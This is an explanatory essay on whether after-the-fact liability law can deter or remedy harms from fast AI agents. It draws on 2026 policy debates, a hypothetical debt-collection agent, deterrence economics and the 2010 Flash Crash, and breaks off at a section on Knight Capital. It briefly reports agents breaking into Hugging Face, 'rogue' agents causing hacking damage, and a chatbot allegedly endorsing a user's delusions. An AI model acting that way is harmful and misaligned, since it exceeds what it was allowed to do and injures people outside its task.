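# Whether after-the-fact law can protect people from fast, large-scale AI action

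## The argument and the path from harm to legal remedy

The law protects people from one another largely by responding after something has gone wrong. An injured person sues for damages, a regulator imposes a fine, a prosecutor brings charges, or a judge orders the conduct to stop. These after-the-fact (*ex post*) remedies developed around people and companies, which can usually do only limited harm in a single afternoon. An AI agent, a system that acts toward a goal without a person approving each action, can send messages, move money or alter files millions of times before a court or regulator has read the first complaint. Some people conclude that the main protection for those affected by agents has to come from how the agents themselves behave, rather than from lawsuits and penalties.

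In the autumn of 2026, the US government argued for nearly the opposite. On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that holding AI's creators liable for their products is "the best way to guarantee safety", according to Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development and for a government waiver that would let rival companies hold certain safety conversations. Bessent described the labs as asking for a liability exemption and urged Congress to refuse. Amodei's proposed waiver concerned antitrust law, though OpenAI had separately backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI. Bessent was therefore defending existing liability against an exception, which is a narrower position than a theory of how lawsuits keep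 pace with software.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who was the White House AI czar until March 2026, went further. He argued that market pressure and product liability (a maker's responsibility for harm from a defective product) already discipline AI companies, and that the companies should stop asking for an approval process that would override that discipline (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would still accept transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview.

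The administration has mostly kept to this position. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that on September 29 the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In October a new White House task force warned developers to disclose and repair incidents or face unspecified consequences. The administration may since have softened its approach. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post by the software vendor Emergent, describes November advice that agencies limit regulatory liability for twelve months to encourage companies to report incidents. On December 3 the Justice Department issued guidance on corporate use of AI. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, the guidance creates no new obligations, and the department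 will prosecute misconduct under existing law and will not act as a "general regulator".

Lawyers doubt that existing law can provide a remedy. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports legal experts' view that few precedents settle who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when software acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, says that when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted, "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

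However, Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, supports liability and proposes three legal changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. In Congress, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, which Stanciuc also describes, would make developers liable for failing to place reasonable restraints on their models' hacking abilities. This resembles negligence, the ordinary liability for failing to take reasonable care. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would impose strict liability, under which a developer is liable however careful it was. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that the act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026.

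Gaps of this kind are doctrinal, and a legislature can close them. The complaint about speed would remain, because even under a flawless liability statute, a court hears the case after the harm has happened.

### Agents, third parties and two kinds of rule

Definitions of an AI agent vary mainly in breadth. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) defines an agent as a system that changes the world directly instead of only producing text for a person to act on. Under this definition, a system that books flights is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts an itinerary is not. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes drones, vehicles and agents created by other agents.

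An agent usually has a developer, who builds the underlying model; an operator, who deploys the agent; and a user, who gives it tasks and is often the operator's own employee. Everyone else the agent affects is a third party. In an example Riedl and Desai cite, a shopping agent paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, and the loss fell on its user, who had chosen to use it. A third party has not agreed to any terms of service, cannot switch the agent off, and may not know it exists. Riedl and Desai observe that computer science has mostly theorized about the relation between an agent and the person instructing it, whereas the law governing human agents has long dealt with the third parties those agents transact with.

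A stranger who suffers a loss would naturally turn to tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation from a wrongdoer they had no contract with. The alternative is a before-the-fact (*ex ante*) rule, such as a product test, a license requirement or a design standard, which applies whether or not anyone has been harmed. Most dangerous activities are subject to both. For example, a driver needs a license before setting out and can be sued after a crash.

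### A false debt notice on its way to court

Suppose a collection agency gives an AI agent a file of unpaid medical bills and tells it to recover what it can. The agent looks up current addresses by name and birth year, and when two people match, it writes to both. Overnight it emails 40,000 people who owe nothing, demanding $180 from each within ten days and mentioning their credit records. One recipient, a retired teacher, pays. Six things have to happen for the law to put this right and prevent it from happening again.

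A legal remedy requires someone to notice the harm. The teacher assumes the bill is real because of a hospital stay last year. Recipients who do spot the mistake each see only one wrong email and have no sign of the other 39,999. Regulators depend on reports, and *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, finds that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that outsiders investigate them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident far more conspicuous than a batch of wrong bills, California officials said it fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold.

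Next, the claimant has to trace the harm to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. The email may carry the agency's name, but the fault could lie in the agency's instruction, a vendor's address-matching tool or the developer's model. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The possible defendants hold the records that would settle the matter, and a claimant often sees them only through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence that begins once a suit is under way.

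A lawsuit requires a legal right that covers the loss, a court with power over the defendant, and a claimant who finds suing worth the trouble. A lawyer's first hour may cost more than $180. American law helps in this case. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 forbids false statements about a debt and lets a successful claimant recover legal fees and up to $1,000 on top of the actual loss. But if the recipients sue together in a class action, the Act caps the additional sum for the whole class at $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. Split among 40,000 people, that is at most $12.50 each. If an agent harms someone outside debt collection, there may be no similar statute.

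How much the claimant must then prove depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the claimant need only show that the defendant's system caused the loss. Under negligence, the claimant must also show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which depends largely on what the defendant could foresee. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect plaintiffs to use AI companies' public warnings about their own products as evidence of foreseeability, and defense lawyers to present the same warnings as proof of care. Blycha and colleagues add that the defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. An agency therefore could not escape liability by showing that nobody predicted this particular mix-up of names. However, the debt collection statute excuses a collector that proves its error was unintentional and happened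 despite reasonable procedures to avoid it. A well-documented test of the agent might count as such a procedure.

A claimant can collect on a judgment only if the defendant has money or insurance and is within the court's reach. An agent lets a firm with five employees injure as many people as a bank could, and such a firm may go bankrupt before it has compensated them all. Blycha and colleagues argue that insurance matters to defendants too, because strict liability would deter companies from using agents at all unless they had some way to manage and insure the exposure.

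The last step is a change in conduct, which an award of damages does not itself require. The agency must pay the teacher, but it can choose whether to repair the matching rule unless a court issues an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. If the fault lies in the developer's model, the judgment does not bind other agencies that use the model, because they were not parties to the case. Human agents know that they can face financial and even criminal penalties, as Riedl and Desai note, but software agents face none. To change the software agent's behavior, someone has to rewrite the instruction, retrain the model or withdraw it.

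A victim gets a remedy only if all six steps succeed. If each had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the whole path would succeed about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). These odds are invented, and they overstate the difficulty in one respect, because a single persistent claimant who completes every step may protect everyone else. The agency might also switch the agent off the next morning, without a court being involved, because so many people are calling.

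### The argument in numbered form

The case contains every ingredient of the argument against relying on after-the-fact law:

1. AI agents act faster than courts and regulators respond.
2. One fault reaches many people, because many actions, and often many copies of an agent, depend on the same model or rule.
3. Many of the people harmed never bring a claim.
4. Neither money nor a court order can undo some of the harm.
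5. Therefore the protection of third parties must lie in the agent's own conduct.

The four premises are claims of fact, and each could be true of some harms and false of others. The teacher's $180 loss fits the first three but not the fourth, since a refund with interest more or less repairs it. Blycha and colleagues state the first premise strongly. They say that where courts answer questions about agents at all, they do so "slowly, retrospectively", through processes unconnected to the digital systems that caused the trouble.

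If all four premises are true, after-the-fact remedies cannot be the main protection against harms of this type. Line 5 is a much stronger claim, because the protection it describes is built in, meaning that the agent itself applies limits on harming third parties through training, instructions or checks in its software. Reaching that conclusion requires at least two further claims. One is that other early safeguards fall short. A license condition requiring an employee to check a sample before any batch of notices is sent might have caught the error without any change to the agent. Blycha and colleagues also start from the slowness of courts, but they propose a public registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, with machine-readable legal terms that software evaluates at the moment of each act. Much of that system lies outside the agent.

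The other missing claim is that built-in protection works and that its mistakes, which an agent would make at the same speed and scale, do less harm than the protection prevents. The Justice Department's December guidance makes the related point that instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves establish that a company's compliance program is effective.

Like the opposing argument, the administration's argument judges one instrument and then draws a conclusion about another without examining the second. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objects to people who treat this as a reason against regulation.

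### Compensation and deterrence

After-the-fact law compensates victims for their losses. It also prevents losses through deterrence, because people who expect to pay for harm take care to avoid it. An agent's speed affects compensation and deterrence differently.

Compensation still works fairly well when it comes late. A court can add interest to a late payment, and a two-year wait for $180 is more a nuisance than an injustice for the teacher. An agent's speed makes compensation harder because the agent can harm more people before it stops. More claimants then compete for the defendant's money, and more victims give up before they are paid.

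Deterrence operates before the agent acts. The threat of liability can influence the manager who decides whether to test the address matching before launch, and that manager decides at human speed, perhaps weeks ahead. A judgment three years later can still affect the decision if the manager expects it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators relied on this reasoning when they called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI. They argued that liability would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents. Bessent's sentence about guaranteeing safety is also a claim about deterrence. To refute these claims, a critic has to show that the expected penalty is too small, too unlikely or too easy to escape to change what the company does beforehand, not just that courts are slow and agents are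 fast.

Once the threat has failed and the agent is running, two periods matter. Stopping time runs from the first harmful act until the conduct ends, and payment time runs from the harm until victims are compensated or the wrongdoer is penalized. If the agency shuts the agent down after nine hours and settles after three years, the nine hours determine how many people get a false notice, and the teacher waits three years for the $180. A provisional injunction, which a judge can grant before trial, can shorten stopping time without affecting payment time. The slowness of lawsuits mostly affects payment time, whereas the damage a fast agent can do depends on stopping time.

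## How the threat of liability prevents harm, and when it fails

Supporters of liability can concede that courts are slow and still argue that the threat of a judgment can prevent harm by persuading companies to test their AI agents before launch.

Economists reduce the company's decision to a comparison. A firm that cares only about money takes a precaution if

B < q × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the harm it would prevent, and q is the chance that the firm will have to pay for that harm. Suppose the vendor of the collection agency's address-matching tool can spend $2 million testing it on people who share a name and birth year, and the tests would prevent $10 million of harm. If the vendor is certain to pay for the harm (q = 1), the tests save it $10 million, so it runs them. If it expects to pay only one time in ten (q = 0.1), they save it $1 million, and it launches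 without them. The decision flips at q = 0.2.

If a case has only a probability q of ending in a judgment, a court can compensate by multiplying damages by 1/q. For example, if one such case in ten ends in a judgment, awarding $100 million for $10 million of harm makes the vendor's expected payment $10 million (0.1 × $100 million), the same as if liability were certain. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, use this reasoning to argue that courts should ordinarily award more than the victim lost if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The simple multiplier is not always right. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, describes one way of setting penalties under which the best penalty is no higher than the harm divided by q, and another under which it could be higher or lower.

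The inequality includes neither the agent's speed nor the court's. If a faster agent would do $1 billion of harm without the tests, the vendor has more reason to run them, and even a 1-in-400 chance of having to pay would be enough (q × L = $2.5 million). Speed alone therefore does not stop liability from deterring harm, provided that the vendor could pay $1 billion.

A lawsuit can also damage a company's reputation long before the judgment. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites evidence that companies fear the reputational damage from litigation more than the money they lose in it. A suit filed in December 2025 concerns a man who killed his mother after a chatbot allegedly endorsed his delusions about her. The complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI has said in a related case that it tested the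 model thoroughly. The allegation about testing became public years before a verdict was likely.

### What weakens the threat

For some harms, q is close to zero because the law recognizes no claim. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, gives the example of a sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Negligence law requires people to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so the developer would owe the customer nothing, and nobody can sue the agent. He calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". People who received the false debt notices would probably have no claim either if Congress had not passed a statute on debt collection.

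Even when someone must pay, the developer and the operator may each expect the other to do so, because the law has not settled how they share responsibility, as Eastland reported. If the vendor and the agency each see a 15% chance of having to pay, neither will spend $2 million to prevent $10 million of harm. Software companies also disclaim liability in their contracts, as *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out, though third parties have not signed those contracts. Other victims have a claim but never bring it, which lowers q further.

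In theory the multiplier could correct for all of this except a q of zero, but American courts can use it only within limits. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution. A multiplier of ten just fits, since it makes the punitive part nine times the loss. If only one victim in a hundred wins a judgment, the formula gives punitive damages of 99 times the loss, which a court would almost certainly strike down. The Court added in 2007 that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, but a multiplier for scattered victims has to count that harm.

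A firm can also lower q itself. Suppose the vendor can spend $500,000 to avoid keeping the records that would link the false notices to its tool, which cuts its chance of paying from 100% to 10%. Its expected cost is then $1.5 million, less than the $2 million for testing. A tenfold multiplier would make testing cheaper again, but the court would have to know how many cases had stayed hidden because the records were missing.

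A court cannot collect more than the firm owns, however large a multiplier it applies to damages. A vendor worth $50 million loses $50 million whether its agent does $100 million of harm or $1 billion, so it gains nothing from a precaution that would reduce the harm from $1 billion to $100 million. The agent's speed does matter here, because it lets a small firm cause a loss far beyond its assets, and the firm does not count the part of L that it cannot pay when it decides which precautions to take.

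The firm also has to imagine the harm in advance. If nobody at the vendor has considered that two people might share a name and a birth year, the vendor's estimate of L is zero, and it won't test for that case however severe the liability rule is. A firm that expects surprises may still respond to the rule by starting with 100 notices instead of 40,000.

Delay weakens the threat of liability because people discount future payments, counting them as less than the same payment today. At 10% a year, a certain bill of $10 million due in five years counts as $6.2 million now, still well above the cost of testing. The judgment would have to be about 17 years away before the vendor skipped the tests. Delay matters more when q is low. At q = 0.3, the expected bill is $3 million, enough to justify testing if it were due today, but five years away it counts as only $1.9 million. A manager who is racing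 a rival, or who expects to have changed jobs by then, may discount much more steeply. At 50% a year, even a certain judgment four years away counts for too little to justify testing, unless the court adds enough interest to make up for the wait.

### When to prefer liability and when to prefer regulation

Before-the-fact rules fail in other ways, so liability's weaknesses do not always make such rules the better choice. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a suit, and what each system costs to run.

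Liability works better than regulation when firms understand their risks better than officials do, because it lets firms choose their own precautions. AI developers have this advantage in knowledge. They hold most of the technical expertise, and Ramakrishnan notes that outside testers depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation for access to their systems. But a developer can know more than any regulator and still not know what its model will do, and an operator that rents the model may know less than either.

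The largest AI developers could compensate the victims of most accidents short of a catastrophe, but a five-person agency could not. Shavell's reasoning favors regulation for the agency, because a license condition applies before launch no matter how little money the firm has.

How likely a wrongdoer is to avoid being sued depends on the kind of harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a single company with its own technical staff, and it published a detailed timeline of the intrusion within weeks. A person who gets one false bill has no comparable evidence. Liability can therefore do much more to prevent such intrusions than to prevent small overcharges.

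Liability usually costs less to administer than inspection, because courts spend money only after an accident, while inspectors also have to check firms that would never have caused one. But when thousands of operators run AI agents on copies of one model, a single test before release covers every copy and may cost less than litigating the same fault in dozens of courts. That saving would not extend to inspecting every operator's instructions to every agent.

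Together, the four conditions favor regulation for small operators and scattered losses, and make liability more attractive where a solvent developer harms someone able to sue. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right amount of care, and that using both is generally better. A regulator lacks the information to tailor its rule to each firm, so a uniform standard is too lax for the riskiest ones. Liability gives those firms a reason to do more than the standard requires, while the standard requires a minimum level of care from firms that expect to escape suit or go bankrupt.

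### Liability as the center of AI governance

Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main tool for governing AI. He was responding to an article by Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, which treated tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived. Weil argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that companies building advanced AI impose risks on other people. A company that has to pay for those risks will look for the cheapest way to reduce them, and no official has to work out what that is.

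Current law would have to change first. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer legal article, names two shortcomings: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. His *Your AI Breaks It?* addresses the first by comparing advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities to which the law already applies strict liability because they remain dangerous even when people are careful. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), he would also add compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that no insurer could cover.

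His solution to the bankruptcy problem is to use those punitive damages to collect for a possible catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals the danger, while the company can still pay. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $200 billion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $2 million, but a company worth $5 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected bill for the catastrophe is only $50,000. If a court adds about $200 million to the award whenever the smaller accident happens, the company's expected bill rises by about $2 million (1% × $200 million), which makes up for what it couldn't pay after a catastrophe.

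This works only if a smaller harm tends to come before the catastrophe and the same precautions would prevent both. The court must also estimate the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened. The $200 million is twenty times the victim's loss, well above the ratio the Supreme Court normally accepts, so Weil is right that the law on punitive damages would have to change.

Ramakrishnan agrees that tort law matters but argues for negligence over strict liability. One reason is that AI systems can benefit people who never pay the developer. For example, a freely available security model might enable $10 million of cyberattacks, prevent $50 million of others, and earn its developer $5 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $5 million by releasing it, even though society as a whole would be better off. Under negligence, a court can weigh those benefits when deciding whether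 the release was reasonable. He concedes that even negligence liability could discourage useful releases, because courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive.

Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about conduct that nobody foresaw. In a manuscript from July 2026, Weil argues that when a model develops behavior that scientists cannot predict, a court can identify "no reasonable precaution" that the developer should have taken, so a negligence claim fails. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer sued over its model's dangerous conduct had pleaded that the conduct was impossible to predict. The defendants argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This suggests that developers do not expect juries to accept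 unpredictability as an excuse, though the evidence is modest because the litigation is recent and mostly about chatbots.

He proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to help victims who cannot prove what went wrong inside a company. A victim who showed that an agent had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. One version would count as a malfunction anything that would be a crime or a serious civil wrong if a person did it. The doctrine would raise q but still let the developer try to show that it had been careful.

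That chance matters most when a harm would bankrupt the company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion, and gives the costs and effects of three safety programs. The last two columns below add the expected losses, assuming the developer is always liable.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total expected cost | Society's total expected cost |
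|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program. Under negligence, if courts would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer does better by choosing that one, because it then faces no liability and pays $50 million in total. Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, but his numbers do not support this if money is the only motive. The developer's expected loss with no precautions is $100 million, so it will not spend $200 million on the comprehensive program under any rule that can take only the company's assets, even though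 that program is by far the best for society.

### When liability makes things worse

Ramakrishnan also argues that the threat of liability can itself cause harm, under either rule. A company that investigates its product's dangers creates evidence that could be used against it in court. The records can help prove that the product caused an injury, and they show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. They may also help the company prove that it was careful. Regulators usually require makers of other dangerous products to test them anyway, but AI developers mostly face no such requirement.

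The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do, and the logs may help the victim of a cyberattack trace the attack to the model. If anyone can download the model, the victim will struggle to show which model the attacker used. The riskier form of release can therefore carry less liability. Negligence law offsets this somewhat, because a jury may decide that publishing the model was careless. Under strict liability, carelessness doesn't matter, so the difficulty of proof still favors publishing.

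The threat of liability does little to deter a company that already expects to be ruined. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has caused $20 billion of harm and is waiting for the trial. It could rush out a new system with a 10% chance of earning $30 billion and a 90% chance of earning nothing and causing another $10 billion of harm. If it waits, its owners lose the full $5 billion. If it gambles and wins, they keep $15 billion after paying the judgment. On average, the gamble is worth $1.5 billion to the owners and costs society a net $6 billion. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection". It can happen only between the harm and the judgment, so a slower court leaves more time for it. Delay therefore weakens the law's protection even if nobody discounts the future.

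He suggests that legislatures could add damages when a company failed to look for the harm it caused, and could make executives personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not hired independent investigators. He doubts that these changes would be enough and concludes that developers need regulation before harm occurs, which is a different remedy from building protection into the agent. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now writes that they are emerging.

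### What insurers can add

Insurance could solve part of this problem. An insurer with enough money can pay victims when the company cannot, and it can charge careless companies more, so that carelessness costs them money every year instead of once in court. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance depends on both effects. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt the second effect, because insurers tried to play the same role in cybersecurity for more than two decades and did little to reduce their customers' risk.

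The insurers lacked data on attacks. Companies had to report breaches of personal data but could, and often did, keep most other attacks secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims did not predict new ones well. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected wave of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

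They also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires that didn't show how a company had set up its defenses, and insurers that inspected more closely risked losing customers to competitors. Premiums therefore depended mainly on a company's revenue or industry. A company that spent $2 million on better security might see almost no change in its premium, so insurance did not pass on the incentive that liability was supposed to create.

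Even the insurers' own claims files often didn't show which safeguards had worked. The lawyers whom insurers supplied after an attack sometimes preferred not to record what had been in place, in case the information came out in a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan fears the same problem among AI developers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers of most agents and chatbots to have the same trouble learning which safeguards work, but not insurers of self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count. Many customers also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce more claims at once than an insurer can pay.

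Insurers have had some success in improving cybersecurity. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits worried insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity beyond a password, an industry standard. The two accounts are compatible, because insurers can spread a safeguard that is easy to name and check, but AI agents have few such safeguards so far. Several start-ups are competing to help insurers price AI risk and offer dedicated coverage, according to a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI. The reply's author works for one of these start-ups.

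Schwarcz and Wolff prefer California's approach in S.B. 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. The law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. No company would spend $2 million on testing to avoid a penalty of that size, so the law's value depends on what companies disclose in their reports.

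### Bills in Congress and the new European rules

The proposals now before American lawmakers mostly try to raise q. Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced their bill around October 1 (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley had called for new AI rules at a hearing the day before, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

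The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the federal hacking statute. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face the same liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to install reasonable safeguards. Murphy said that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison can deter executives even when their company could not pay damages, because bankruptcy would not shorten their sentences. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help someone who pays a false invoice.

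Trahan's CLAIM Act covers more than hacking, but it was still a draft when she presented it on October 7, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The AI LEAD Act of 2025, an earlier bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would let victims bring product liability claims against AI companies under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Proposals like these can change what a company does today only if the company expects Congress to pass them.

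The European Union has already revised its Product Liability Directive, in 2024, to treat software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, which is close to what Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. If technical complexity makes the case too hard to prove, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

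The Directive still leaves out much of the harm that agents do. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company could not use it if an agent broke into its systems. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss, so the retired teacher could not recover the $180. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped victims who sued for negligence, but the European Commission withdrew it, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, as Tech Policy Press reported.

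## How much harm builds up before anyone can stop it

When an agent keeps making the same mistake, a simple formula gives the damage:

harm = actions per day × share that go wrong × loss per wrong action × stopping time

An agent system that performs 2 million actions a day is well within reach. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, and a group that size gets to 2 million if each agent acts once every seven minutes. If 0.1% of the actions are wrong and each mistake costs somebody $40, the system makes 2,000 mistakes and does $80,000 of damage a day. The total is $240,000 if the operator stops it after three days, and $7.2 million if the operator stops it after ninety.

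The formula does not include the time taken to pay victims, because late payment weakens deterrence but does not add victims. Suppose the operator stops the system after three days but takes three years to compensate the victims. At 5% interest, the delay adds about $38,000 to the bill, slightly less than the $40,000 that another twelve hours of operation would have added.

The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, but often it doesn't. The debt collection agent finished emailing all 40,000 of the wrong people overnight, so switching it off the next morning would not have stopped any of the emails. The notice gave people ten days to pay, though, so a correction sent that morning would have reached most of them before they lost any money. In other settings harm speeds up, for example when each forced sale of a share lowers the price of the next.

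### Detection, decision and correction

Stopping time has three parts. Detection lasts from the first harmful act until someone who could intervene learns of it. Decision lasts until that person orders a stop, and correction lasts until the agent has stopped. A stopping time of ninety days might consist of eighty days in which complaints sit in a customer service queue, nine days of argument about whether the agent is at fault, and one day to remove it. In that case, a faster off switch would save at most one day.

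An agent's speed matters much more after its mistakes are detected than before. Suppose one mistake in 10,000 leads to a complaint that reaches somebody who can act on it. On average, the agent makes 10,000 mistakes before the first such complaint, which at $40 each comes to $400,000. A faster agent makes those mistakes sooner, but the complaint also arrives sooner, so the average harm before detection is the same whether it takes five days or five minutes. After detection, managers take just as long to decide what to do, and a faster agent makes more mistakes in the meantime.

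This reasoning fails if victims notice the harm only after a fixed delay. If people find the missing $40 on a monthly statement, an agent working ten times as fast does ten times the damage before anyone complains.

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

The best measurements of these delays come from automated trading. For decades, computers have traded faster than people can follow. Exchanges log every order, and American regulators have reconstructed the worst failures almost second by second.

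On May 6, 2010, share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. In mid-afternoon, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth more than $4 billion. Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, wrote in his statement *Crash Cart* that the sale sent the markets "into shock". The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When other automated traders began passing the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

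According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trading program began selling E-Mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. and had sold about 35,000 by 2:45. In those thirteen minutes, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought only about 50,000. Within four and a half minutes, the E-Mini fell 5% and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, fell 6%. Standing orders to buy SPY had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level.

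At 2:45:28 the futures exchange, CME, automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. It does this when the next trades could set off a chain of further sales at prices outside a permitted range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could occur (IFM, 2011). The E-Mini had just reached its low for the day, and its price then stabilized and began to recover.

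CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing back buyers and helping the wider market recover. The company was praising its own safeguard, and any pause at the bottom of a fall comes before a recovery, whether or not it causes one. Still, the fall had been getting steeper until the second the pause began, so coincidence is a weak explanation.

The pause covered only the E-Mini. The worst disruption to US shares, which trade on many exchanges, came afterwards. Many automated traders had withdrawn, and some of the remaining offers to buy were placeholders at one cent per share that nobody had expected to use. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. By 3:00 most prices had returned to normal.

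The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, published preliminary findings on May 18 and a final report on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The final report, which explained about half an hour of trading, came 147 days after the crash. Five years after the crash, prosecutors charged a London trader whose fake orders they said had contributed to it. CME's computers had responded to prices and orders alone, so nobody had to identify a cause or a culprit first.

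### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all US share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes through a software error that a second reviewer could have caught. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the loss happened.

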